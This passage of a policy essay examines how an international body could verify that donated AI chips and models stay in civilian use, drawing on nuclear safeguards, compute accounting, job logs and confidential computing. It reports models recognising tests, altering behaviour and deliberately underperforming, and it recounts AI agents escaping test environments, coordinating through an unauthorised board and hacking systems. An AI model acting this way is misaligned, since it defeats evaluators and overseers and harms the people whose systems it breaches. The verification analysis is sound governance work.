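| What it could refuse | Technical support, extra data and later versions, if it has not published them | Places for military staff, and future courses for that state |
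| What it could undo | Nothing, since deleting its own file leaves every other copy intact | Nothing, though it could withdraw a certificate |

The body would have more control if it kept the weights and ran the model on its own computers. Ministries would log in, and the body could close the account of any ministry that broke the rules. But the hotline would have to send patients' voices abroad, and it would stop working whenever the connection failed or the body had a dispute with the government. A poor country might reasonably prefer to download the model. The body would then have to rely on what it did before publishing the model, because almost nothing it did afterwards would affect the copies.

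### Measures short of inspection

A body that cannot send inspectors can still ask for an end-use pledge, a signed statement of what the recipient will and will not do with the help. India's test strongly supports naming the forbidden uses in the pledge. The phrase "peaceful purposes" would let the army in the speech example call its listening post defensive, whereas "no interception of communications for armed forces or intelligence services" would not. The pledge should cover adapted copies and course materials as well as the original model, and should still apply if the state leaves the organisation. A promise on behalf of the whole government is stronger than one from the ministry that wants the help, since a health minister, for example, may have no authority over the army.

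The body could publish each project's purpose, budget, recipients and pledges, which would cost little and let outsiders help monitor the projects. Canada and India did not publish their 1960 fuel terms. Both wanted to keep the letter that set them out confidential, and the Canadian diplomat would not let the Americans keep a copy. If the terms had been public, members of parliament in Ottawa and other nuclear exporters could have objected while Canada was still delivering fuel. Publication could put recipients at risk, since a list of which ministries run which models may also help hackers. The body could leave out technical details and still name the recipient and the purpose.

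Vetting means examining a project before agreeing to it. For the speech model, staff could ask who besides the hotline would want it, how much work an army would have to do to adapt it, and whether a version trained mainly on medical conversations would serve patients equally well. They could also check whether the engineers applying for the course were seconded from the armed forces. Staff cannot predict what a government will want in five years, and vetting that is too strict will keep out honest applicants with few records to show. Its great advantage is that it happens before the body has committed itself. Canada raised safeguards seriously only after it had committed its money and reputation to the reactor, so, as its diplomat told the Americans, it "had to settle for the best it could get".

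A body that can suspend its help keeps some power over the recipient after the first instalment. Suspension works best when the recipient still needs something, so the body could release training, data and support in stages and ask for a short report before each one. If it learned of the army's project, it could withhold the next stage until the government explained itself. Suspension might harm the hotline's patients for a decision that generals made, so the body would do better to stop new help first and continue basic repairs. Even a full suspension may not sway a government that has another supplier, as India's experience with Canada and the Soviet Union suggests.

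Someone also needs the authority to order the suspension. Under WAICO's two-thirds rule, any group with more than a third of the votes cast could block a suspension to protect a friendly government. The Council could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance that the Secretariat will pause a project whenever a required report is late, and that resuming it requires a vote.

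## How civilian use of AI could be verified

Suppose an international body gives a state 10,000 AI chips, and the state promises to use them only for civilian work and agrees to admit inspectors. The inspectors could ask where the chips are, how much computing they have done, what kind of workload they ran, and who used the resulting models and for what purpose. Only the last question is about civilian use, because a state could account for every chip and every operation while its air force used the models.

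Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns chips and computing, because researchers mainly want to limit the development of very powerful models. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They mention limits on military AI, perhaps including restrictions on training with weapons data, as one rule governments might want to verify, but they caution that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

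### Where the chips are

Chips are easier to check than models because a chip can be in only one place. A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and address, and inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a state had moved 500 of its 10,000 chips elsewhere, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing the move, as long as nobody could forge the serial numbers.

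Baker and colleagues would track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its building plans, as they do at nuclear plants, to look for rooms that might hold undeclared chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds checks on buyers, like those banks make on new customers. The main gap is the chips already in use. By one estimate, Nvidia, the leading maker, shipped nearly 4 million for data centres in 2023 alone.

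A chip could also report its own location. One method is to time its reply to a message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 km away. This could show that the chip has not left the region, but not whether it is in a hospital or a nearby barracks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists location tracking among the methods that might need more research.

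Governments can gather some evidence without the other side's permission, from customs records, large payments and satellite pictures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a public database that uses customs and production figures to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Such estimates are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at the equivalent of more than 460,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90 per cent range from 395,000 to 570,000. The difference between the two ends of that range is enough to fill 17 data centres with 10,000 chips each.

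Official records also miss smuggled chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US prosecutors broke it up. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

### Huawei's Horinger site, seen from outside

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips operating there have as much computing capacity as about 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye based the estimate on satellite pictures and public documents, without access to the site. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger.

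They began with the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power the building can supply to its computers. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Others in the north of the campus looked nearly identical but had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably do not house powerful AI chips. Blurred fan blades in some pictures, and what looked like water vapour above a tower in another, suggested which buildings were running.

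The satellites could not photograph the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of an H100's performance, and 8,000 of an older type. Each step adds uncertainty, and their 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

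Outside observers can also follow the construction of a site this large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first operating building to June 2025. Another government would have had about 20 months to ask what the site was for.

But the pictures cannot show whether the computing is civilian or military, because a turning fan looks the same whether the chips below it are forecasting rain or analysing pictures of warships. Huawei's documents indicate that many of the servers are meant for training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of users, though they do not identify any.

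### How much computing the chips did

An electricity meter gives a first estimate of how much computing a data centre has done. Chips draw more power when they work harder, so an inspector who knows the type of chip can convert energy into an approximate number of operations. Wasil and colleagues warn that such rough measurements may reveal only large violations.

Baker and colleagues describe a more precise method that resembles nuclear accounting. The operator declares every large job, and sensors on or near the chips record power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all the chips' activity. If the chips used more power than those jobs needed, or the jobs took suspiciously long, the operator may have been running something else.

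Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs took place. An operator can save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors could load one of these copies on a computer they trust, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and see whether they get roughly the next copy. They would choose a few stretches at random, because repeating the whole job would take as much computing as the original. Researchers still need better ways to detect faked records.

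Precise accounts might require a sensor for every chip, so a worldwide system could need millions. Using one sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. Both governments would also have to examine the designs, since a sensor built for inspection could contain a hidden device for spying or sabotage.

Chips could instead keep their own records. Many have a feature called secure boot, which allows only approved basic software to run. That software could sign a record of the code and data behind each model. This would give inspectors the most detailed view, but hardware security has a poor history. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own relevant technologies and those of its rival AMD. Some flaws can't be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

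Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, if the rules covered only very large training jobs. Few people have been paid to develop verification technology. Grants for one leading approach, tamper-proof devices that monitor chips from outside, came to $4.1 million in 2024.

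### A month of training, or 150 seconds of adaptation

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on large losses of plutonium because a bomb needs several kilograms of it. The example of the state with 10,000 chips shows why AI inspectors are unlikely to have a workable equivalent, an amount of computing below which military use is not a concern.

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves 40 per cent of that. Together they perform:

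**10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second**

Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, enough for a large training job. According to Gomes, the EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities".

Now suppose the army wants to adapt an existing model to its own documents. The model has 10¹¹ active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each piece of text, and the documents contain 10⁹ words or word-pieces. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

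**6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations**

At 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, the adaptation takes 150 seconds. The data centre could do more than 17,000 such jobs in a month.

A 1 per cent error in measuring the month's computing would equal the computing used for about 170 adaptations. To detect a single adaptation, inspectors would have to measure to within about 0.006 per cent. In the reprocessing plant described earlier, a 1 per cent error amounted to ten bombs' worth of plutonium, which inspectors already considered a serious problem.

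Lowering the threshold would cover far more computers. Eight of these chips, which fit in one server, could do the adaptation in a little over two days if they had enough memory. A threshold that covered this job would therefore apply to ordinary servers in universities, hospitals and small companies. Inspectors would have thousands of places to visit and would still have to find out what each job was for.

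An army may not need to train its own model, because it could use a civilian one. An officer who asks a civilian model to summarise an intelligence report has put it to military use, but counting operations would not distinguish that request from a similar one by a doctor. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each word-piece, so a reply of 1,000 word-pieces from a model with 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on one chip.

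The amount of computing needed to train a significant model keeps falling, even for large models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on social media and said that many of the models used far less. The short-lived US export controls on unpublished models had the same threshold, so they would have missed most of the Claude models released that year.

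backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the statement covered only most of the models, so the largest could have used more. The bad news is also less immediate than it sounds. On the same assumptions about speed and use, all of Horinger's estimated chips working together would need about 36 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Developers that train in weeks therefore still need sites large enough for satellites to photograph, though they may need smaller ones each year.

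Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a compute threshold whenever developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. That could keep a rule on powerful models up to date, but it would not help much to verify civilian use, because adapting a model already takes so little computing.

Kaplan's article discusses a different metric, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would restrict the most capable models, even those trained with little computing. But armies would adapt models after that stage, so their work would not change the pretraining loss.

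### What kind of workload it was

Training a model and answering users' requests produce different patterns of power use, and inspectors may be able to tell them apart without looking inside the chips. Baker and colleagues consider power monitoring a useful supplement but too coarse to verify rules about particular kinds of training or use. Training on hospital scans, for example, can produce much the same pattern as training on drone footage.

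Devices that intercept data passing between chips would give inspectors more detail. Inspectors could compare a sample of the traffic with what the declared job should produce. But the best versions of these devices require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. And if the chips encrypt the traffic, nobody can analyse it unless the operator shares the key.

The operator's own records are a simpler source. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its user, chip type and running time. The log would also list the code and data for research jobs and the model for users' requests. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

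Dean and Larsen want to find out whether companies are slowing the development of more capable AI, so their categories separate that work from everything else. An inspector could ask for a "military" label instead. A log entry that lists an air force as the user and drone footage as the data would be better evidence of military use than any power reading. But the operator writes the log and could omit the entry or describe it falsely.

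Sensors would help to reveal omissions from the log, but only large ones. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could keep the auditor's error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat. That would be a good result for their purpose, but in the data centre with 10,000 chips, 6 per cent of a month's computing would be enough for about 1,000 military adaptations.

Their method of choosing projects for closer study would also need to change. They suggest that companies describe, say, 30 projects drawn at random in proportion to the computing each one used. A job that took 150 seconds of a month would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of being drawn. Inspectors looking for military use would do better to search the log by user and data, and to pick some small jobs on purpose.

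A few companies may soon let outsiders see such records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute. It also announces a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations a permanent place in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would resemble resident inspectors, but Anthropic chose to invite them, and their job is to check safety practices, not to look for military customers.

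Some researchers want to go beyond recording jobs and build chips that cannot run without a licence. A licence could cover the size of a job or the code it uses, but not how an officer later uses the output. Governments would also worry that a foreign body could switch off their computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Who used the model, and for what

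Testing can show what a model is able to do. If the speech model from the medical hotline transcribes crackling radio calls unusually well, it may have learned from military recordings, or from paramedics calling from noisy ambulances. A test is more informative when the ability has few civilian uses, such as recognising types of missile launcher, but even then it does not show that anyone has used the model to find one.

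Customer records offer more direct evidence of whether AI use is civilian. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it knows which account sent each request and may know what the request was. A defence ministry's account would be easy to find, though a contractor's might not be. The text of the requests is often missing, because some customers pay for a service that deletes it. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, companies would not have to keep transcripts for those customers. Armies and hospitals both have obvious reasons to want this service.

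No company has records of how a model is used when users run it themselves, so an inspector who wanted to know how an army used one would have to get that information from the army. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models and that free software let people run smaller versions on ordinary computers.

People who worked on a military project can tell inspectors about its purpose when monitoring equipment cannot detect it. For example, an engineer may know that a project listed as a "logistics assistant" chooses artillery targets. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly and in private, and ask only about an agreed subject so that the staff do not give away other secrets. Inspectors could compare several people's accounts, and whistleblowers could report a breach anonymously.

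Governments can also reward whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues cite the US financial regulator, which pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A state's own employees would take a much greater risk. The regulator operates under domestic law, whereas an engineer who exposed a military project to foreign inspectors might go to prison.

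Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. But the army can adapt an existing model with six engineers it trusts. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that these methods are reliable for small-scale use. They also expect AI to take over some of the engineers' work, which would leave even fewer people to interview.

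National intelligence agencies may discover a project without anyone's cooperation, but they often cannot reveal how they know. A government that accuses another on secret evidence is asking other states to trust it, and smaller states have few means of checking the claim.

Even proof that a defence ministry used the model for soldiers' pay would leave the two sides arguing unless the promise defined "military use".

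### Cost, intrusion and readiness

The table's account of how ready the hardware methods are is based on what Baker and colleagues found in mid-2025. The other entries include proposals and practice from 2026.

| Method | What it helps to establish | Cost and intrusion | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, customs and power data | Location and approximate size of large sites | Fairly cheap, needs little or no access | In use |
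| Chip register with random inspections | Location and number of chips | Moderate cost, visits to data centres | Inspection methods exist, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Automatic location reports | Approximate location of each chip | Requires manufacturers' cooperation | Needs more development |
| Power and other sensors | Amount of computing | Up to one sensor per chip, plus trusted computers to analyse the data | Unsolved technical problems |
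| Devices that intercept data between chips | Amount and kind of workload | Access to very sensitive traffic, possibly new hardware | Early research |
| Records made by the chips | Amount and kind of workload | Possibly the replacement of millions of chips | Basic features exist, but their security is doubtful |
| Job logs with outside audit | Amount, kind and some users | Wide access to company records | Detailed proposal, with some voluntary disclosure |
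| Tests of models | What a model can do | Access to the model | In use for safety, with a pilot of confidential tests |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially all four, including purpose | Cheap, but risky for staff | Ready to use, with uncertain reliability |

The methods that reveal the most about civilian use rely on people and records, and they are also the easiest to start with. An AI body could ask for logs of computing jobs and the right to interview staff in its next agreement, without waiting for a new kind of chip. This evidence would be weaker than what nuclear inspectors get from a sealed container, because people can lie and operators can falsify logs.

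### Checking a military site without seeing its secrets

Inspectors might have to examine an army's computers to find out whether civilian help has reached it. Few governments would agree to that, because a rival might copy the models, and users' requests would reveal which places and people the armed forces were watching.

Even a data centre's address may be sensitive, because an enemy could bomb it. Baker thinks governments could accept that risk, since nearly all of them have disclosed where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. The contents of the computers are a harder problem, because reading a model's training data can reveal much of what makes the model valuable, whereas an inspector can count missiles without learning how they work.

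One proposed solution is confidential computing, in which a computer program processes the secret data and the inspectors receive only the result. In rough outline, the army and the inspectors first agree on a program and examine its code. The army then supplies its model and the inspectors supply the details of their test, both encrypted so that only this program, running on a particular chip, can unlock them. The chip runs the program and signs the answer, which might be a single "pass" or "fail", and neither side sees what the other supplied.

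The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to run safety tests confidentially. The partners in that pilot were willing, but an army would have to trust the chip to withstand a hostile intelligence service. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the versions available in 2025.

Physical separation could make up for chips with weak security. The inspectors would supply and guard a small group of computers, while the army controlled the room around them and everything that left it, so neither side could easily cheat alone. By limiting the output to a few characters, the army could prevent even a malicious program from leaking a model.

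Inspectors could use such a room to check whether any of an army's models is an altered copy of the donated speech model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a program could compare each model's weights with the original's and output yes or no. A yes would be strong evidence that the army had broken an assistance condition. However, the test would cover only the models that the army had brought into the room. It would also miss a new model that the army had trained on the speech model's outputs, because the new model's weights need not resemble the original's.

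A fixed program can run only the checks that both sides foresaw. Human inspectors could follow up a suspicious result, but they would remember what they saw. An AI inspector could also follow up and then have its memory erased. But the two governments would first have to agree on whose AI to use, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it.

Inspectors could also skip military sites and check only that civilian equipment stays in civilian hands. This would work reasonably well for the 10,000 chips, because any chip moved to an army would be missing from the civilian data centre. It would not work well for models, because an army can copy a model without removing the original.

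## Whether the IAEA model carries over to AI

Inspectors could account for 10,000 donated chips but would struggle to show what anyone did with a donated model. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are seldom specific about what its inspectors would look for. Most of them want an agency that watches the development of very powerful models, whether the customer is a hospital or an army. Their argument has five premises:

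1. Advanced AI depends on a scarce input that outsiders can track.
2. Inspectors can measure what matters.
3. Governments gain something by accepting inspection.
4. The strongest military powers accept it too, or the agency can safely leave them out.
5. Governments that break the rules suffer for it.

All five premises hold to some degree for nuclear energy, though punishment is unreliable. For AI, the two technical premises are partly true, and the three political ones are more doubtful.

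### Two designs for an agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that academics, companies, governments, the Pope and UN Secretary-General Guterres all proposed an IAEA for AI in mid-2023. None offered a detailed plan, and critics attacked the idea.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify countries. Its auditors would check whether a government had adequate rules for AI and a regulator able to enforce them, and would leave individual companies to that regulator. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The paper takes this design from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which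 lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The Task Force cannot fine anyone, but a listing harms a country because banks elsewhere treat business with it as riskier.

The plan covers only civilian AI. A country with a good civilian regulator could be certified while its military trained any AI system it chose, and the auditors would have no reason to ask about it. The civilian-only scope makes the organisation easier to join, since no government has to open a military site.

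Belfield's plan follows the nuclear model more closely. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest models and share the benefits of the technology. It would directly monitor whether companies and data centres complied, and might eventually inspect them. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would be the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, and would promise not to use their own chips for excessively risky training. The plan's other two institutions are national regulation, which the agency would harmonise, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the largest models together.

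Belfield's proposed AI agency has no civilian limit. The paper quotes Article II of the IAEA's Statute, which bans furthering "any military purpose", but tasks the AI agency with ensuring that advanced AI is "not developed or deployed in an unsafe or insecure manner". An air force could meet that standard by training a targeting model in a well-guarded data centre and testing it thoroughly, while a company that let thieves copy the weights of its medical model would fail. Most of the duties also fall on companies, which must notify their government before a large training job. A defence ministry that trained its own model would be part of the government it had to notify.

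Neither agency exists. Belfield expected one to grow out of the national AI safety institutes, which would agree on how to test models, and the regular AI summits, which would turn those methods into standards. Monitoring would follow, then trial inspections of data centres. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the United States has since withdrawn from joint testing with the other institutes. The United States and Britain also declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain's institute, the best known of the national institutes, still relies on companies to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily.

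A French government commission had also proposed a World AI Organisation, which would set binding standards and define how to audit compliance with them. Governments later founded a similarly named organisation, WAICO, but the available evidence suggests that it does not conduct audits.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

The comparison with the IAEA is strongest on chip supply. Belfield points out that each dual-use item on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Fewer than 1 per cent of high-end chips are the most advanced AI type. A basic chip register would need reports from only six firms: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

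This argument also answers critics who say that AI, unlike nuclear material, is intangible software. Belfield replies that a finished model is intangible, but training it takes a lot of expensive equipment and electricity.

The reply assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that better models will keep needing much more computing. He envisages a single training job of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, ten thousand times GPT-4's, and concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if developers found large savings through better algorithms. Developers have found some of these savings. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than five times the computing that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Chips are still scarce and trackable, but the number of chips is a weaker guide each year to what their owner can build. It was always a poor guide to military use, because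 adapting a model takes so little computing.

### Rost's objection: judging a model more capable than its inspectors

Rost argues that nuclear accountability works because inspectors don't need to know how to design a bomb, and that AI inspectors would need comparable expertise. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, count centrifuges and measure isotopes however skilled the scientists they are inspecting. To judge whether a model could help design a dangerous virus, inspectors have to recognise a good answer, and they may be unable to do so once the model's abilities in the field exceed their own.

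Models also differ from uranium in that they can behave differently when inspected. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, that they were being tested, and notes that they change their behaviour when they do. Even a well-designed test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may also be due to poor prompting or deliberate underperformance by the model.

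Disclosure alone would not fix this. Rost contrasts advanced models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Outsiders cannot examine COMPAS because its maker keeps the method secret, and a court order could solve that. But inspectors could have all of an advanced model's weights and training records and still be unsure what it can do. An "IAEA for AI" that ignored this difference would, in Rost's words, "transfer the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

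Rost developed the framework, rated the six cases alone, and offers the general patterns as hypotheses. But the point about inspectors does not depend on those ratings and still deserves an answer.

The IAEA model may still be useful for AI even if inspectors cannot prove that a model lacks a hidden ability. Nuclear inspectors cannot prove that a country has no hidden weapons programme, as Iraq showed, and governments have found their conclusions useful anyway. But the IAEA can look for particles that enrichment leaves on walls, and a model's hidden ability may leave no comparable trace.

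Inspectors could instead use AI to test AI, which would narrow the skill gap. But they would then have to trust their own tool, and Rost lists AI used to govern AI as one of the hardest cases for oversight.

The best answer to Rost's objection is to avoid rules that require such judgements. An agency that checked civilian use would need to know whether an air force had an account, who worked on a project and where the chips were. Interviewing an engineer or reading a customer list takes ordinary investigative skill, however capable the model is. The objection is therefore a serious problem for an agency that certifies models as safe, but much less of one for an agency that checks civilian use. Checking civilian use would, however, depend on staff and records that a government can control.

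### What a government would get in return

Countries accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they wanted reactors they could not build. For AI, Belfield proposes offering chips, which many governments need. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and that the graphics chips used for AI are available in only 30 of those countries. A country that learned to build reactors could eventually manage without its supplier. But advanced chips become outdated within months or years, so a buyer who wants to keep up has to return to the seller, who can renew the conditions with each sale.

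The offer is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a government may have other ways to get what it wants, such as downloading a model, buying smuggled chips or finding a supplier with fewer demands. DeepSeek built R1 under severe export restrictions, and Huawei has filled a large site at Horinger with its own chips. Belfield argues that smuggling is small in scale and that a competitive Chinese supply chain is years away. That may still be right for the largest training jobs, but an army that wants to adapt a published model doesn't need large-scale smuggling or a competitive Chinese supply chain.

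The other reason is that large quantities of advanced chips appeal mainly to governments rich enough to house them. Most countries could not fill a large data centre even if the chips came without conditions. Belfield expects that big importers without strict AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would resent the conditions.

Assistance conditions might suit shared computing much better than chip sales. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of chips, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies, that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool's operator would keep the chips, know which ministry had each account and be able to close an account. Xinhua's report mentions no assistance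 condition, but the founders could write one into the first user agreement.

Access to chips would not persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. It would have to value assurance about its rivals, which states in the NPT also get from inspections of one another. Anthropic has made a similar argument about slowing AI development, saying that a laboratory would need others to stop under the same conditions and that each would have to be able to verify that the rest had stopped. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company adds that earlier verification systems took decades to build, that "we don't have that long", and that the AI problem is "much more challenging than with other technologies".

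Gomes wants to build the checks into chips so that poorer countries can keep using downloadable models, and concludes that this will probably require an institution similar to the IAEA but not identical to it. For governments that fear losing access, this is a more attractive bargain than Belfield's because the reward is continued openness. Gomes's approach would take years to reach the chips already in use.

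### The calls for a watchdog in 2026

Guterres revived the idea in Barbados on 23 November 2026, when he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. They could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue it. One candidate for the post had already called for regulation like that of nuclear weapons, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

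The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI needs the same standard. He wanted common ways to evaluate and verify risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also warned that the line between civilian and military technology is "blurring", and repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

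Company leaders had addressed the Security Council two months earlier, on 23 September, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In February, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had suggested that an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate regulation, according to the Independent on Saturday's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). At the September meeting, he asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings about vulnerabilities. Xinhua's account of the speech, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), does not mention an agency.

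Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems that let states assess advanced models and verify commitments; and common tests, with a duty to notify others of serious incidents. Like the NPT, the ban would forbid a single use of the technology and leave the rest alone, including most military uses. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons under a convention with no inspectors, so the ban would add most if it came with the proposed verification.

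Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for licences for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. He asked for more open-source AI and mandatory sharing of complete records of what AI agents had done. More open-source AI would make an inspectorate's work harder, since open models spread to users nobody can visit, but complete records would help anyone investigating an incident.

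In July 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director of the IAEA, said that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to take in everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, and questioned how anyone could claim to govern it all together. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, in which governments would work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). However, the IAEA's work with companies rests on treaties and agreements that governments signed, and AI has no equivalent.

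In these news reports, neither Guterres nor any of the speakers who addressed him and the Council proposed limiting an agency to civilian AI. Most of them want rules for the most capable models, and a model can escape its developer's control in civilian use as well as in military use.

Guterres's framework could still end up limited to civilian AI. He told the Security Council to build cooperation through the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, and the General Assembly has restricted both to the non-military domain. If diplomats negotiated the framework there, they would have to leave out military AI or first change those terms. The Assembly may reconsider the terms at its session opening in September 2027, about two months before Guterres's deadline.

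### Would the strongest powers accept inspection?

The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15 per cent, according to 2025 figures that Gomes cites. An agency that included neither country would cover roughly a tenth of that performance.

The nuclear system has a similar gap for its five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Someone who only wants to prevent the spread of advanced AI to new countries could accept the same arrangement, but Guterres, Bengio and the company heads are worried about the leading developers. In July 2026, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database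 of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts both incidents. An agency that exempted the United States would have had no right to investigate either incident at OpenAI.

The United States has rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the country would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. A year later he said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That same month, President Trump gathered AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for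 independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Russia also wants states to keep control, though it uses the language of multilateral diplomacy. According to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador said that humans must control what AI does, that each state should decide on those controls itself, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and proceed by consensus. Consensus would give Russia a veto over the rules, and national controls would leave nothing for an international inspectorate to inspect. In the same report, France's foreign minister urged governments to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight.

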